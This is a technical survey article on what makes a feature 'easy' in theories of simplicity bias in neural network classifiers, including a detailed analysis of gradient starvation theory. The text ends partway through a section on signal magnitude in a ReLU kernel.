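# What makes a feature easy to learn in theories of simplicity bias

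## Six properties that can make a feature easy

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples, which it can usually classify correctly in more than one way. Photographs of cows and camels, for example, differ in the shape of the animal and also in the background, since most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Any property of the input that helps predict the label is a feature, or cue. Networks that learn by gradient descent tend to rely on some cues and neglect others that predict the label as well or better. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias because they think the networks use the simple or "easy" cues, but they agree much less on what makes a cue easy.

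Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a task that isolates the tendency. Each image is a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, stacked vertically. Images in one class pair a zero with a car, and images in the other pair a one with a truck, so either half is enough to determine the label. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, then scrambled one half at a time by replacing it with the same half of a randomly drawn image, so that it carried no information about the label. Scrambling the photographs left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, while scrambling the digits removed any relation between output and label. The photographs were still learnable, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy on cars and trucks alone.

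Several properties could explain why the digits are easier to learn. A linear rule on pixel brightness separates zeros from ones almost perfectly but does much worse on cars and trucks. Digits are bright strokes on black, so the pixels that change with the label change a great deal. Zeros also resemble one another more than cars do. Size is a poor explanation, because both halves measure 32 by 32 pixels and the digit leaves most of its half black. The other three properties all favor the digits, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and different theories of simplicity bias define "easy" by different ones.

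### Terms from machine learning

Most of the theory concerns two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The network turns an input $x$ into a single number $f(x)$, the logit, whose sign gives the predicted class and whose size indicates confidence. The cross-entropy loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, which is 0.69 when the logit is zero and 0.007 when it is 5 on the correct side. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction of steepest decrease; the stochastic version computes each step from a small batch of examples. Once an example has a large logit on the correct side, it hardly affects the weights. At a logit of 5, the gradient of its loss with respect to the logit is about one seventy-fifth as large as at zero.

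A training set is linearly separable if some weighted sum of the input coordinates, plus a constant, is positive for every example of one class and negative for every example of the other. A two-layer ReLU network, also called a one-hidden-layer network, can represent nonlinear rules as well. It computes many weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero (the "rectified linear unit") and combines the results with a second set of weights: $f(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,w_j\cdot x)$. Its decision boundary, where the logit $f(x)$ is zero, consists of flat pieces joined at angles.

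Whether the boundary bends depends on the data. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a network of this kind with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the boundary curved and used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes, the network separated them using only the horizontal coordinate.

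Even two-layer networks are hard to analyse, because their output depends on products of weights that all change at once. Many theorems therefore apply to very wide networks, in which each parameter barely moves during training. The output is then nearly a linear function of the parameters, and training depends on the inputs only through a fixed measure of similarity between pairs of them. This measure is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Two inputs count as similar if a small parameter change that raises the logit of one also raises the logit of the other. The kernel splits learning into directions, called kernel features, which may mix colour with shape or match nothing that a person would name. Gradient starvation theory ranks kernel features by strength, which is the singular value attached to each. This strength is different from any property of a named cue.

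### Predictivity, availability and shortcuts

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives separate names to how well a cue predicts the label and how easy the cue is to use. The first, predictivity, is the share of training examples that can be labeled correctly from the cue alone. A cue that is right on 900 of 1,000 examples has a predictivity of 0.9. In the paper's synthetic data, a cue is a number $z$ that follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other. The best guess of the label is the sign of $z$, so predictivity is $\rho=\Pr(y=\mathrm{sign}(z))$, and $\mu=1.28$ gives 0.9. If the classes alternate along a line, the sign is a bad guess, and predictivity has to refer to the best rule that uses the cue.

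Availability is whatever makes a network use a cue more than the cue's predictivity warrants. To detect it, Hermann and colleagues score how far a trained network's decisions follow one cue rather than the other, then subtract the score of the statistically optimal classifier. A positive difference means the network over-relies on the first cue. Availability is defined by this effect, so saying that a network uses colour because colour is more available explains nothing unless we also say what makes colour more available. The six properties are candidate explanations.

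The core feature is the one that defines the task, such as the shape of the cow. A shortcut feature, such as the grass, predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) formalizes this distinction, with cows and camels as its running example. Given a set of possible test distributions, the "invariant" (core) features are those used by the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over the set, and the rest are "spurious" (shortcuts). In the task with digits and cars, neither half is core until someone specifies what the labels mean.

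This definition doesn't require a shortcut to be easy to learn, although Hermann and colleagues' does, since they reserve "shortcut" for the more available and less predictive cue. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) constructs a shortcut that is hard to learn. Its digit images carry watermarks from a bank of random patterns, with a different bank for each source of images. The watermark helps predict the label, but only a network that has memorised the bank can use it, and the experimenters can make the bank as large as they like.

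### The definitions

The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$, it is $\min_i y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)/\|w\|$. In the simplest synthetic cue of Shah and colleagues, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a boundary at zero has a margin of 0.1. The margin depends on the space in which it is measured, because the same two images can be far apart as pixels and close together as activations inside a network. The margin of a single cue can also differ from that of a whole classifier. One cue with values +1 and −1 allows a margin of 1, while a classifier that adds up 100 such cues has a margin of $\sqrt{100}=10$. Linear classifiers on separable data approach the largest possible margin if gradient descent on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) runs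 indefinitely. On that account, training should favour using many cues, which is a problem for a theory of why networks use few.

Signal magnitude is the size of the part of the input that depends on the label. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) write each input as $x=v_c+v_s+\xi$, a core vector plus a shortcut vector plus noise. The signal magnitude of a cue is the length $\|v\|$ of its vector, so a cue that shifts one coordinate by 3 and another by 4 has magnitude 5. Magnitude is easy to confuse with margin because multiplying a cue by ten multiplies both by ten, but magnitude describes the average example and margin describes the worst one. In the cue that runs from 0.1 to 1, the average positive example is at 0.55, while the worst is at 0.1, which is the margin.

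Input dimension covers two quantities that act differently. One is ambient dimension, the total number of input coordinates among which a cue must be found. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses strings of bits in which $c$ bits carry the core cue, $s$ bits the shortcut and $u$ bits nothing, so the ambient dimension is $n=c+s+u$. A cue that depends on three bits is one of 19,600 possible triples when the input has 50 bits, but one of only 1,140 when it has 20. All cues in an input share the same ambient dimension, so ranking them by ease also requires something that can differ between them, such as how many bits each involves.

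Footprint is the number of coordinates or pixels that a cue occupies. A 64-by-64 patch covers 4,096 pixels, about 8% of a standard 224-by-224 image. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, measure a cue's signal by its pixel count, and more pixels make a cue easier. If $k$ pixels each shift by $m$, the signal vector has length $m\sqrt{k}$, so 100 pixels that each shift by 0.1 give a magnitude of 1. More pixels make a cue easier when they repeat the same information. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, makes cues harder by giving them more bits. The label is the parity of a hidden half of the bits (whether the number of ones among them is odd or even), and no single bit carries any information about it. With 10 bits there are 252 possible halves, and with 20 bits there are 184,756. A larger footprint can therefore make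 a cue easier or harder, depending on whether the extra coordinates repeat the cue or have to be combined to read it.

The degree of nonlinearity is how far a cue's rule is from linear, and researchers measure it in several ways. Shah and colleagues count the minimum number of linear pieces that a piecewise linear boundary needs for the best accuracy on that cue. If the two classes alternate in $k$ separate slabs along a coordinate, the count is $k-1$, so five slabs need four pieces. Qiu and colleagues use polynomial degree. With bits written as +1 and −1, the parity of three bits is the product $x_1x_2x_3$, which has degree 3. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, distinguish only between a cue that a single linear layer can extract and one that requires exclusive-or, the parity of two bits. Rules with equal counts can still differ in difficulty. Qiu and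 colleagues also study "staircase" rules, which add up $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and so on. The time to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree, but the time to learn a staircase of the same degree grows only polynomially, because learning each term helps with learning the next.

The usual formula for the noise level is the noise-to-signal ratio of Yang and colleagues, $R=\sigma/\|v\|$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the cue's random variation and $\|v\|$ is the size of its signal. A deviation of 0.5 on a signal of 2 gives 0.25, and a smaller ratio means an easier cue. This ratio is easily confounded with predictivity. In the synthetic data of Hermann and colleagues, the ratio is $1/\mu$, and a predictivity of 0.9 always corresponds to a ratio of 0.78. The ratio no longer determines predictivity when something other than random variation makes the cue fail, as in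 the data of Yang and colleagues, where some images of a class carry a different shortcut from the majority.

The word "noise" has several meanings. Wolff and Wolff use it for three things: how much a cue varies within its class, how much the cues of different classes overlap, and how often the cue is present, which is predictivity. Shah and colleagues call a cue 10% noisy when a tenth of the examples fall at random on either side of the boundary. Half of those still land on the correct side, so the cue is 95% predictive. Their noise parameter therefore sets predictivity.

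Linear decodability is the accuracy with which a linear classifier reads a cue from a network's internal activations, usually before the network is trained. Hermann and Lampinen froze networks with random weights, fed them images and fitted a logistic regression to the activations. In one set of images, each showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter, and the classifier had to identify either the large letter or the small ones. It was right more than 60% of the time using activations from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet and about 25% of the time using activations from an untrained ResNet-50, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

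That gap, on the same images, is the reason to treat linear decodability separately. A researcher can compute the other five properties from the dataset after choosing which part of the input is the cue and how to scale it, but linear decodability also depends on the network. So does margin when a theory defines it by a network's activations or by the boundary learned in training.

| Property | Measured quantity | Easier when | Set by | Line of work that relies on it |
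|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Distance from boundary to nearest example, in a stated space | Larger | Data, or network if measured in its activations | Theories of fully trained classifiers (Nagarajan and colleagues) |
| Signal magnitude | Length of the label-dependent vector | Larger | Data | Theories of early training (Yang and colleagues) and of very wide networks (Hermann and colleagues) |
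| Ambient dimension | Total number of input coordinates | Smaller | Data | Theories of how networks learn parities and staircases (Qiu and colleagues) |
| Footprint | Coordinates or pixels that the cue occupies | Larger, if they repeat the cue | Data | Image experiments (Wolff and Wolff); enters theory through signal magnitude |
| Degree of nonlinearity | Linear pieces, or polynomial degree | Smaller | Data | Theories of feature learning (Shah and colleagues; Qiu and colleagues) |
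| Noise level | Standard deviation divided by signal magnitude | Smaller | Data | Theories of early training (Yang and colleagues) |
| Linear decodability | Accuracy of a linear classifier on activations | Larger | Data and network | Experiments on untrained networks (Hermann and Lampinen) |

### Other meanings of "easy"

Qiu and colleagues note that different works have "drastically different notions" of what makes a feature easy, and Paren still finds no consensus on what "simple" means. The six properties are not the only ones proposed. Marty and colleagues define simplicity by description length, the number of bits it takes to write a rule down. Their ideal learner minimises that length plus the extra bits each example takes because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to write down and half an extra bit per example, while a finer one takes 1,000 bits and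 0.05 extra bits per example. The crude rule has the shorter total for fewer than 2,000 examples, and the finer one for more than 2,000. Predictive power is a separate term in this total, so it is not part of the definition of simplicity.

Paren suspects that the rival definitions correlate strongly outside specially constructed data, since each in some way measures the information needed to describe a rule. This is plausible for linear pieces, polynomial degree and description length, but it fits signal magnitude and footprint badly. For example, doubling a circle's diameter increases its footprint but doesn't change the length of the rule "blue means class one".

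Some work also defines "easy" as "learned first". Qiu and colleagues quantify a feature's complexity by when and how it is learned under gradient-based training. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), a paper on language models, trains a small proxy model for a few iterations and counts an example as easy if its loss falls steadily or ends up low. This method takes little compute and needs no list of cues in advance, but if "easy" means "learned first", a feature's easiness cannot explain why it is learned first.

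### Theorems, experiments and natural images

A theorem can show that, under stated assumptions, a given property is enough to produce the bias. Nagarajan and colleagues choose tasks on which a classifier should succeed. The core cue predicts every label and has the same distribution in training and test data, and the shortcut has only two values in training. In their analysis, the core cue is also linear. These restrictions rule out the familiar explanations, such as that the core cue was noisy and the shortcut supplied missing information. If a linear classifier still uses the shortcut, the cause must be more basic. This conclusion covers linear classifiers on data of that kind, and extending it to a deep network would require further evidence.

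Controlled experiments supply some of that evidence, because they show whether changing a property alters what an actual network does. Wolff and Wolff enlarge a coloured circle and record how often the network follows it when cues conflict. But it is hard to change only one property. A larger circle occupies more pixels and therefore also has a longer signal vector, so the result supports footprint and signal magnitude equally as explanations. Hermann and colleagues accept this overlap and treat repetition and magnitude as a single factor, which they call amplification. Amplification multiplies a cue's random variation along with its signal, so it does not change the noise-to-signal ratio or predictivity. Any effect of amplification in their synthetic data therefore cannot be due to noise.

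Natural photographs offer much less control. Hermann and Lampinen point out that nobody knows how the visual cues and labels vary together in ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, so they generated their own images. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), earlier measures of simplicity bias, such as how close the decision boundary is to linear, also depend on carefully controlled datasets. Natural images can still show that over-reliance occurs where it matters in practice. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds in photographs and found them more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier would be. They concluded that the background was more available than the bird. To find out why, they went back to manipulating images, removing patches of the background and its colour.

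## Gradient starvation theory and the strength it depends on

Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for simplicity bias. Under cross-entropy loss, examples that a network already classifies confidently hardly affect its weights. For example, a network that becomes confident from colour alone receives almost no gradient for learning shape from the same images, however well shape predicts the label. The mechanism alone does not determine which feature the network learns first. In the first version of the theory, the more frequent feature has the advantage. In a later version, which compares kernel features, the stronger one does.

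### Frequent and rare features

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a one-hidden-layer ReLU network under assumptions strong enough to make its training tractable by hand. They assumed that two inputs have a positive inner product if and only if they belong to the same class, and that each hidden unit initially responds to only one class. The two classes then train separate hidden units, so each class can be analysed separately.

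Every example of that class contains a feature $x_1$, and a fraction $p$ of them also contain a feature $x_2$. Neither feature occurs in the other class. Let $a$ and $b$ be a hidden unit's weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ (both scaled to length 1), and let $v>0$ be its output weight. With very small gradient steps, the weights grow at the rates

$$a' = p\,\frac{v}{1+e^{v(a+b)}}+(1-p)\,\frac{v}{1+e^{va}},\qquad b' = p\,\frac{v}{1+e^{v(a+b)}}.$$

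Only examples that contain $x_2$ increase the weight $b$, and all of those also contain $x_1$. As the network learns $x_1$, the logit $v(a+b)$ of these examples rises, which increases the denominator and slows the growth of $b$, even if the network has learned very little about $x_2$.

If $b$ starts at no more than $p$ times $a$, it stays below that limit. Suppose that training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The logit from $x_1$ alone is then $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, and the logit from $x_2$ alone is at most $p$ times as large. The probability for an input that contains only $x_2$ is therefore at most

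$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-p\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)}}.$$

With $p=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, the logit is 9.2 for $x_1$ and at most 0.92 for $x_2$, so the network is 99.99% confident about $x_1$ and at most 72% confident about $x_2$. The limit for $x_2$ rises to 99% if half of the examples contain it and falls to 52% if one in a hundred does.

The factor $p$ in this bound mostly reflects how often each weight is updated. Every example updates the weight on $x_1$, but only a tenth of them update the weight on $x_2$, so $x_2$ would lag by about this factor even if $x_1$ did not reduce its gradient. The effect of starvation is clearer in how long the network would need to catch up on $x_2$. For the limit on $x_2$ to reach 99%, $\varepsilon$ would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that logits grow more slowly than the logarithm of training time.

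They describe the rare feature as equally informative because its presence determines the class, but its absence provides very little information. If the classes are equally large and $p=0.1$, a rule that uses only $x_2$ labels 55% of the examples correctly, while a rule that uses only $x_1$ labels all of them correctly. These accuracies are the features' predictivities, so a network that prefers $x_1$ is not over-relying on it in the sense of Hermann and colleagues. The theorem is better read as a warning that a network can fail to transfer to inputs where the rare feature occurs alone.

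Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs. They brightened every dog and darkened every cat, then trained a standard deep network on the altered photographs. It classified altered test photographs perfectly but only 43.2% of unaltered ones correctly, which is below chance. They argue that the network relied on brightness because it occurs in every image, while details such as whiskers are much less frequent. But the brightness change also covers the whole image and a linear rule can detect it, so footprint, signal magnitude and linearity explain the result just as well as frequency does.

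### How the theory defines strength

The 2020 version, *Gradient Starvation*, no longer gives frequency a special role. Its theory applies to very wide networks, whose logits are nearly linear in their parameters. Let $\Phi$ be a matrix with one row per training example and one column per parameter, where each entry is the derivative of that example's logit with respect to that parameter at initialisation. If $\theta$ is the change in the parameters during training, the change in the logits is $f=\Phi\theta$.

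The derivation then multiplies each row of $\Phi$ by the example's label, $+1$ or $-1$. Each row of the resulting matrix $Y\Phi$ points in the direction that makes its example more correct. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into three parts:

$$Y\Phi = U S V^{\top}.$$

Row $j$ of $V^{\top}$ is kernel feature $j$, a direction in parameter space, and the diagonal entry $s_j$ of $S$ is its strength. The entry $U_{ij}$ is the weight of kernel feature $j$ in example $i$, and it is positive if learning that feature pushes the example towards its correct label. If every entry in column $j$ of $U$ is positive, learning kernel feature $j$ pushes every example towards its correct label.

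The response $z_j$ measures how much the trained network uses kernel feature $j$:

$$z = U^{\top}Yf = SV^{\top}\theta.$$

The signed logit of example $i$, which is positive when the classification is correct, is $\sum_j U_{ij}z_j$. If one example has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on two kernel features with responses of 2 and 1, its signed logit is $1.6+0.6=2.2$.

Earlier theories mostly used squared error, under which starvation cannot occur in a linearised network. If the target for every signed logit is 1, each response $z_j$ changes at a rate proportional to $s_j^2\left(\sum_i U_{ij}-z_j\right)$. This rate doesn't depend on any other response, so the kernel features learn independently. Under cross-entropy, the gradient from an example depends on its whole logit, to which every kernel feature in the example contributes.

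To handle this interaction, Pezeshki and colleagues add a weight penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss and rewrite the problem in terms of the examples. Let $\alpha_i$ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class on example $i$. It is also the size of the loss gradient with respect to that example's logit, so an example with a small $\alpha_i$ has little left to teach. At the minimum of the loss, the parameters are a sum of the rows of $Y\Phi$, each weighted by $\alpha_i/\lambda$. Substituting this sum leaves one unknown per example instead of one per parameter, and gradient ascent on the rewritten problem gives the "dual" dynamics

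$$\dot{\alpha}=\eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}-\frac{1}{\lambda}US^2U^{\top}\alpha\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When $\alpha$ stops changing, the responses are

$$z^*=\frac{1}{\lambda}S^2U^{\top}\alpha^*.$$

These dynamics take $\alpha$ to the same endpoint as ordinary gradient descent on the weights, but along a different path. The theory therefore describes what a network has learned once training converges, but does not establish that the network learned the strong kernel feature first. It also depends on the weight penalty, because without one the logits on separable data grow forever and there is no endpoint.

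Examples interact through the off-diagonal entries of $US^2U^{\top}$. If an entry is positive, fitting one example also raises the signed logit of the other. These entries are zero if each kernel feature belongs to a single example. They are also zero if all strengths are equal, because the matrix is then $s^2$ times the identity. Starvation therefore requires both unequal strengths and kernel features that are shared between examples.

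### The starvation theorem

The main theorem considers the smallest case with both ingredients, two kernel features with

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{1-\delta^2}&-\delta\\ \delta&\sqrt{1-\delta^2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The coupling $\delta$ is a small positive number. Kernel feature 1 belongs mainly to example 1 but has a weight of $\delta$ in example 2. The same matrix can describe two blocks of examples instead of two single ones. If $s_1>s_2$, the theorem states that

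$$\frac{dz_2^*}{ds_1^2}<0,$$

so strengthening kernel feature 1 makes the trained network respond less to kernel feature 2. (The general definition of starvation in the paper has the response and the strength of the same kernel feature in this derivative, which must be a misprint, since the theorem and the explanation around it both concern the effect of one on the other.)

An example shows how large the effect is. Let the coupling be 0.3 and $s_2^2=1$. Solving the dual dynamics for the point where $\alpha$ stops changing gives these responses:

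| Weight penalty $\lambda$ | $s_1^2$ | Response $z_1$ | Response $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.503 | 0.262 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.847 | 0.262 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.10 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 100 | 5.25 | 0.144 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 4.93 | 2.16 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 7.33 | 1.81 |

With a penalty of 1, raising $s_1^2$ from 2 to 10 lowers $z_2$ by only about 6%, because a second effect offsets most of the starvation. Kernel feature 1 has a weight of 0.3 in example 2, so its growth raises that example's signed logit from 0.50 to 0.86. This lowers the gradient $\alpha_2$ from 0.38 to 0.30, which by itself would reduce $z_2$ by 0.076. But example 1 has a weight of −0.3 on kernel feature 2, so it pushes $z_2$ down until the network fits it. As $\alpha_1$ falls from 0.33 to 0.13, this effect weakens and $z_2$ rises by 0.060. The net loss is 0.017.

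Most of the growing imbalance between the responses comes from the rise in $z_1$. The ratio of $z_1$ to $z_2$ goes from 3.2 to 8.6, and it would have reached 8.0 even if $z_2$ had not changed. A strong kernel feature gets a large response even without starvation, so a network that relies heavily on one is not necessarily starving a weaker feature.

Starvation becomes substantial when the strengths are far apart or the penalty is small. With $s_1^2=100$, $z_2$ is 45% lower than with $s_1^2=2$. With a penalty of 0.01, raising $s_1^2$ from 2 to 10 lowers the response of kernel feature 2 by about 17%. Pezeshki and colleagues also expect harm mainly where strengths differ greatly. In their toy run, with a coupling of 0.6 and $s_2=2$, each step in increasing $s_1$ from 2 to 6 raised $z_1$ and lowered $z_2$.

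The algebra behind the theorem explains why the effect grows slowly. The proof assumes weak coupling and replaces $\log(1-\alpha)$ with $-\alpha$, which is accurate when $\alpha$ is small. Its long expression for the second response then simplifies to

$$z_2^*\approx\frac{s_2^2}{\lambda}\left[e^{-W_2}-\delta\,\frac{W_1+e^{W_2-W_1}}{1+s_2^2/\lambda+e^{W_2}}\right],\qquad W_k=W\!\left(1+\frac{s_k^2}{\lambda}\right).$$

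Here $W$ is the Lambert function, the solution of $We^W=x$. The first strength enters only through $W_1$. When $W_1$ exceeds $W_2$, increasing $W_1$ makes the subtracted term larger, which proves the theorem. But $W$ grows roughly like a logarithm, so making kernel feature 1 many times stronger takes only a modest amount away from kernel feature 2.

The sign of the coupling also matters. If $\delta$ is negative, kernel feature 1 pushes example 2 towards the wrong label, so the network has to use kernel feature 2 more to compensate. With the numbers from the first comparison and a coupling of −0.3, $z_2$ rises from 0.503 to 0.508. A strong kernel feature starves a weaker one only if it helps classify the examples that the network would otherwise use the weaker one to classify.

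### What strength contains

A "strong" feature is not necessarily an easy one, and the two kernel features need not correspond to two cues such as colour and shape. A linear classifier shows why. The derivative of its logit with respect to each weight is the corresponding input coordinate, so $\Phi$ is the table of inputs and the kernel features are easy to calculate.

Suppose the input has two noise-free cues. One is $+3$ for positive examples and $-3$ for negative ones, and the other is $+1$ and $-1$. Multiplying each example by its label makes every row of the matrix $(3,1)$. A matrix with identical rows has only one nonzero singular value, so both cues belong to one kernel feature, which points along $(3,1)$. Gradient descent from zero can only move the weights in this direction. If they reach $c\,(3,1)$, the logit of a positive example is $9c+c$, with 90% from the larger cue and 10%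 from the smaller one.

When the two cues conflict, the classifier always follows the larger one. Reversing the smaller cue on a positive example lowers the logit from $10c$ to $8c$, while reversing the larger one lowers it to $-8c$. The starvation theorem does not explain this strong preference between two equally predictive cues, because there is no second kernel feature to starve. The 90/10 split follows from the amplitudes and would be the same under squared error.

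Hermann and colleagues show that two cues can merge in a similar way. When random variation around the class averages is small, a linear kernel on their data has a single nonzero eigenvalue, which is the sum over both cues of $(a_i\mu_i)^2$, where $a_i$ is the amplification of the cue and $\mu_i$ sets its predictivity. For noise-free cues of sizes 3 and 1, the two terms are 9 and 1.

For a linear classifier with a single input coordinate, the squared strength is the sum of the coordinate's squared values over all training examples, $s^2=\sum_i x_i^2$. Several properties that theories of simplicity bias treat separately affect this sum. Doubling the size of a cue doubles its strength, and so does repeating it across four times as many pixels. Strength also depends on frequency, the property that the 2018 theory studied. A cue of size 1 in every example is as strong as a cue of size 2 in a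 quarter of them.

Random variation also increases strength, although in theories that use the noise-to-signal ratio, noise makes a cue harder to learn. In the synthetic data of Hermann and colleagues, the average squared value of a cue with amplification $a$ is $a^2(\mu^2+1)$, where the $\mu^2$ comes from the signal and the 1 from the variation. This value is 2.64 for a cue with a predictivity of 0.9 and an amplification of 1. A coordinate with no relation to the label has about the same value if its amplification is 1.63.

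The strongest feature can be irrelevant to the label. Suppose four training examples have labels $+,+,-,-$. The first coordinate equals the label, and the second takes the values $10,-10,10,-10$. After multiplication by the labels, the first coordinate is $1,1,1,1$ and the second is $10,-10,-10,10$. Each coordinate is its own kernel feature, with strengths of 2 and 20 respectively. Yet the trained classifier's response to the second is exactly zero, because two examples push its weight up and the other two push it down by the same amount.

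These two kernel features differ in their columns of $U$, which are $\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)$ for the first and $\left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)$ for the second. The signs in these columns record agreement with the labels, while the strength measures only how large the kernel feature is across the training set. Ranking kernel features by strength alone would put the useless one first.

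Hermann and colleagues object that strength "confounds predictivity and availability". They say this in one sentence of their literature review without deriving it, but the formula $a^2(\mu^2+1)$ supports this. Strength increases with amplification, which changes availability but not predictivity, and also with $\mu$, which makes the cue more predictive. We therefore can't tell from a kernel feature's strength alone which of the two made it strong.

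Changing a cue's predictivity doesn't always change its strength, however. If a cue always has size 1 and is the only coordinate, reducing its predictivity from 1 to 0.6 changes the signs in $U$ but not the strength. The theory is still consistent, because the response depends on $U$ and $S$ together, and *Gradient Starvation* defines strength only for kernel features. But the confounding is a problem when someone uses strength to measure how easy a named cue is to learn.

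### The two-moons example

The best-known illustration of gradient starvation, the two-moons experiment, appears to involve margin instead of strength. In this experiment, a small shift of the points made a network ignore the vertical coordinate. After the shift, a straight line could separate the classes with a margin of 0.1 in the input plane. Pezeshki and colleagues tried weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, the Adam optimiser, longer training and other architectures, but none made the network learn a curved boundary. They also tracked two of the responses during training and found that separability increased $z_1$ and decreased $z_2$.

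These responses fit the general idea of starvation, but the experiment does not test the theorem, which concerns a change in $s_1$ with $U$ and $s_2$ fixed. Moving the points changes the inputs used to compute $\Phi$, so it can change both strengths and the coupling at once. Margin does not appear in the theorem, and no step in the derivation connects a margin of 0.1 to a particular value of $s_1$.

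Separability determines whether one feature is sufficient. Suppose, for simplicity, that the horizontal direction is a single kernel feature. Before the shift, some examples lie on the wrong side of any boundary that uses this feature alone, so their entries in its column of $U$ are negative. Increasing the horizontal response raises the loss on these examples. They keep a large gradient, and only the vertical coordinate can correct them. After the shift, every entry is positive, so the network can reduce the loss on every example by increasing the horizontal response. The gradient that would have led the network to learn the vertical coordinate then disappears.

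On this reading, the important change is in the signs of $U$, and kernel feature 1 need not become stronger. The theorem does not cover the two-moons network. In the theorem, kernel feature 1 has only a small weight in example 2, so classifying that example confidently from kernel feature 1 alone would take a very large response. In the two-moons network, one feature is enough to classify the entire training set, which is closer to the usual shortcut problem, where grass is enough to classify nearly every cow.

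### What the theorem depends on

The starvation theorem's predictions depend on strength and coupling. The theorem does not refer to properties of individual cues, so such a property can make a cue easy to learn only by changing the kernel features, their strengths or their weights in the examples. Signal magnitude acts most directly, because a larger signal raises strength. A larger footprint also raises strength if the extra pixels repeat the cue. Noise raises strength too, but it weakens agreement with the labels. Degree of nonlinearity and ambient dimension act through the network's kernel, whose eigenvalues are typically smaller for more complex functions.

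Margin and linear decodability have no fixed relation to strength. Multiplying a noise-free cue by ten multiplies both its margin and its strength by ten, but adding more examples of the same kind increases only its strength. Linear decodability depends on whether a linear classifier can get the labels right, which a large singular value does not guarantee. To confirm the theorem, a researcher who shows that networks prefer the cue with the larger margin, or the more decodable one, would therefore still need to compute $U$ and $S$ for the network and check that the preferred cue corresponds to a stronger, coupled kernel feature.

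The theorem's assumptions make this correspondence hard to establish. It covers a linearised network, whose kernel features stay fixed, whereas an ordinary network changes its kernel as it learns. It covers only two kernel features, and the extension to more than two relies on an informal argument about pairs. It also requires a nearly diagonal $U$, so that each kernel feature belongs almost entirely to its own example or block of examples. Cues in natural images rarely separate this way. For example, the cow and the grass appear in the same photographs.

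Even simple linear shortcut tasks can violate the last condition. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study inputs in which one coordinate always equals the label and another, the shortcut, is ten times as large and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Both coordinates are present in every example, so $U$ is far from diagonal. A linear classifier still depends more on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the preference for large margins and counteract it by controlling the margin during training.

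Evidence from ordinary networks comes mainly from spectral decoupling, a remedy that penalises the squared logits instead of the squared weights, which removes $S^2$ from the equation for $\alpha$. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on Colored MNIST, a digit task in which colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. It raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, although they acknowledge that they tuned it on the test environment.

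## Signal size, frequency and noise in other linearised theories

Three other analyses also linearise training but use squared error, under which gradient starvation cannot occur in a linearised network. They still find that networks favour easy cues, which is possible because one kernel feature may contain several cues. Their explanations for this preference differ. Hermann and colleagues attribute it to signal magnitude, Yang and colleagues to the noise-to-signal ratio, and Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, to how many training examples follow the shortcut.

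### Signal magnitude in a ReLU kernel

Hermann and colleagues prove their theorems for the two synthetic cues introduced earlier, where cue $i$ has class means $\pm\mu_i$ and amplification $a_i$. The cues lie along orthogonal directions in the input, so the average input is $m=(a_1\mu_1,\,a_2\mu_2)$ in one class and $-m$ in the other. The signal magnitude of cue $i$ is $a_i\mu_i$.

For a wide two-layer ReLU network, they use the kernel

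$$k(x,x')=\|x\|\,\|x'\|\,h(u),\qquad h(u)=\frac{1}{\pi}\left(u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}\right),$$

where $u$ is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. This is the part of the neural tangent kernel that comes from the output weights. Changes in the hidden weights add another term, which the analysis leaves out.

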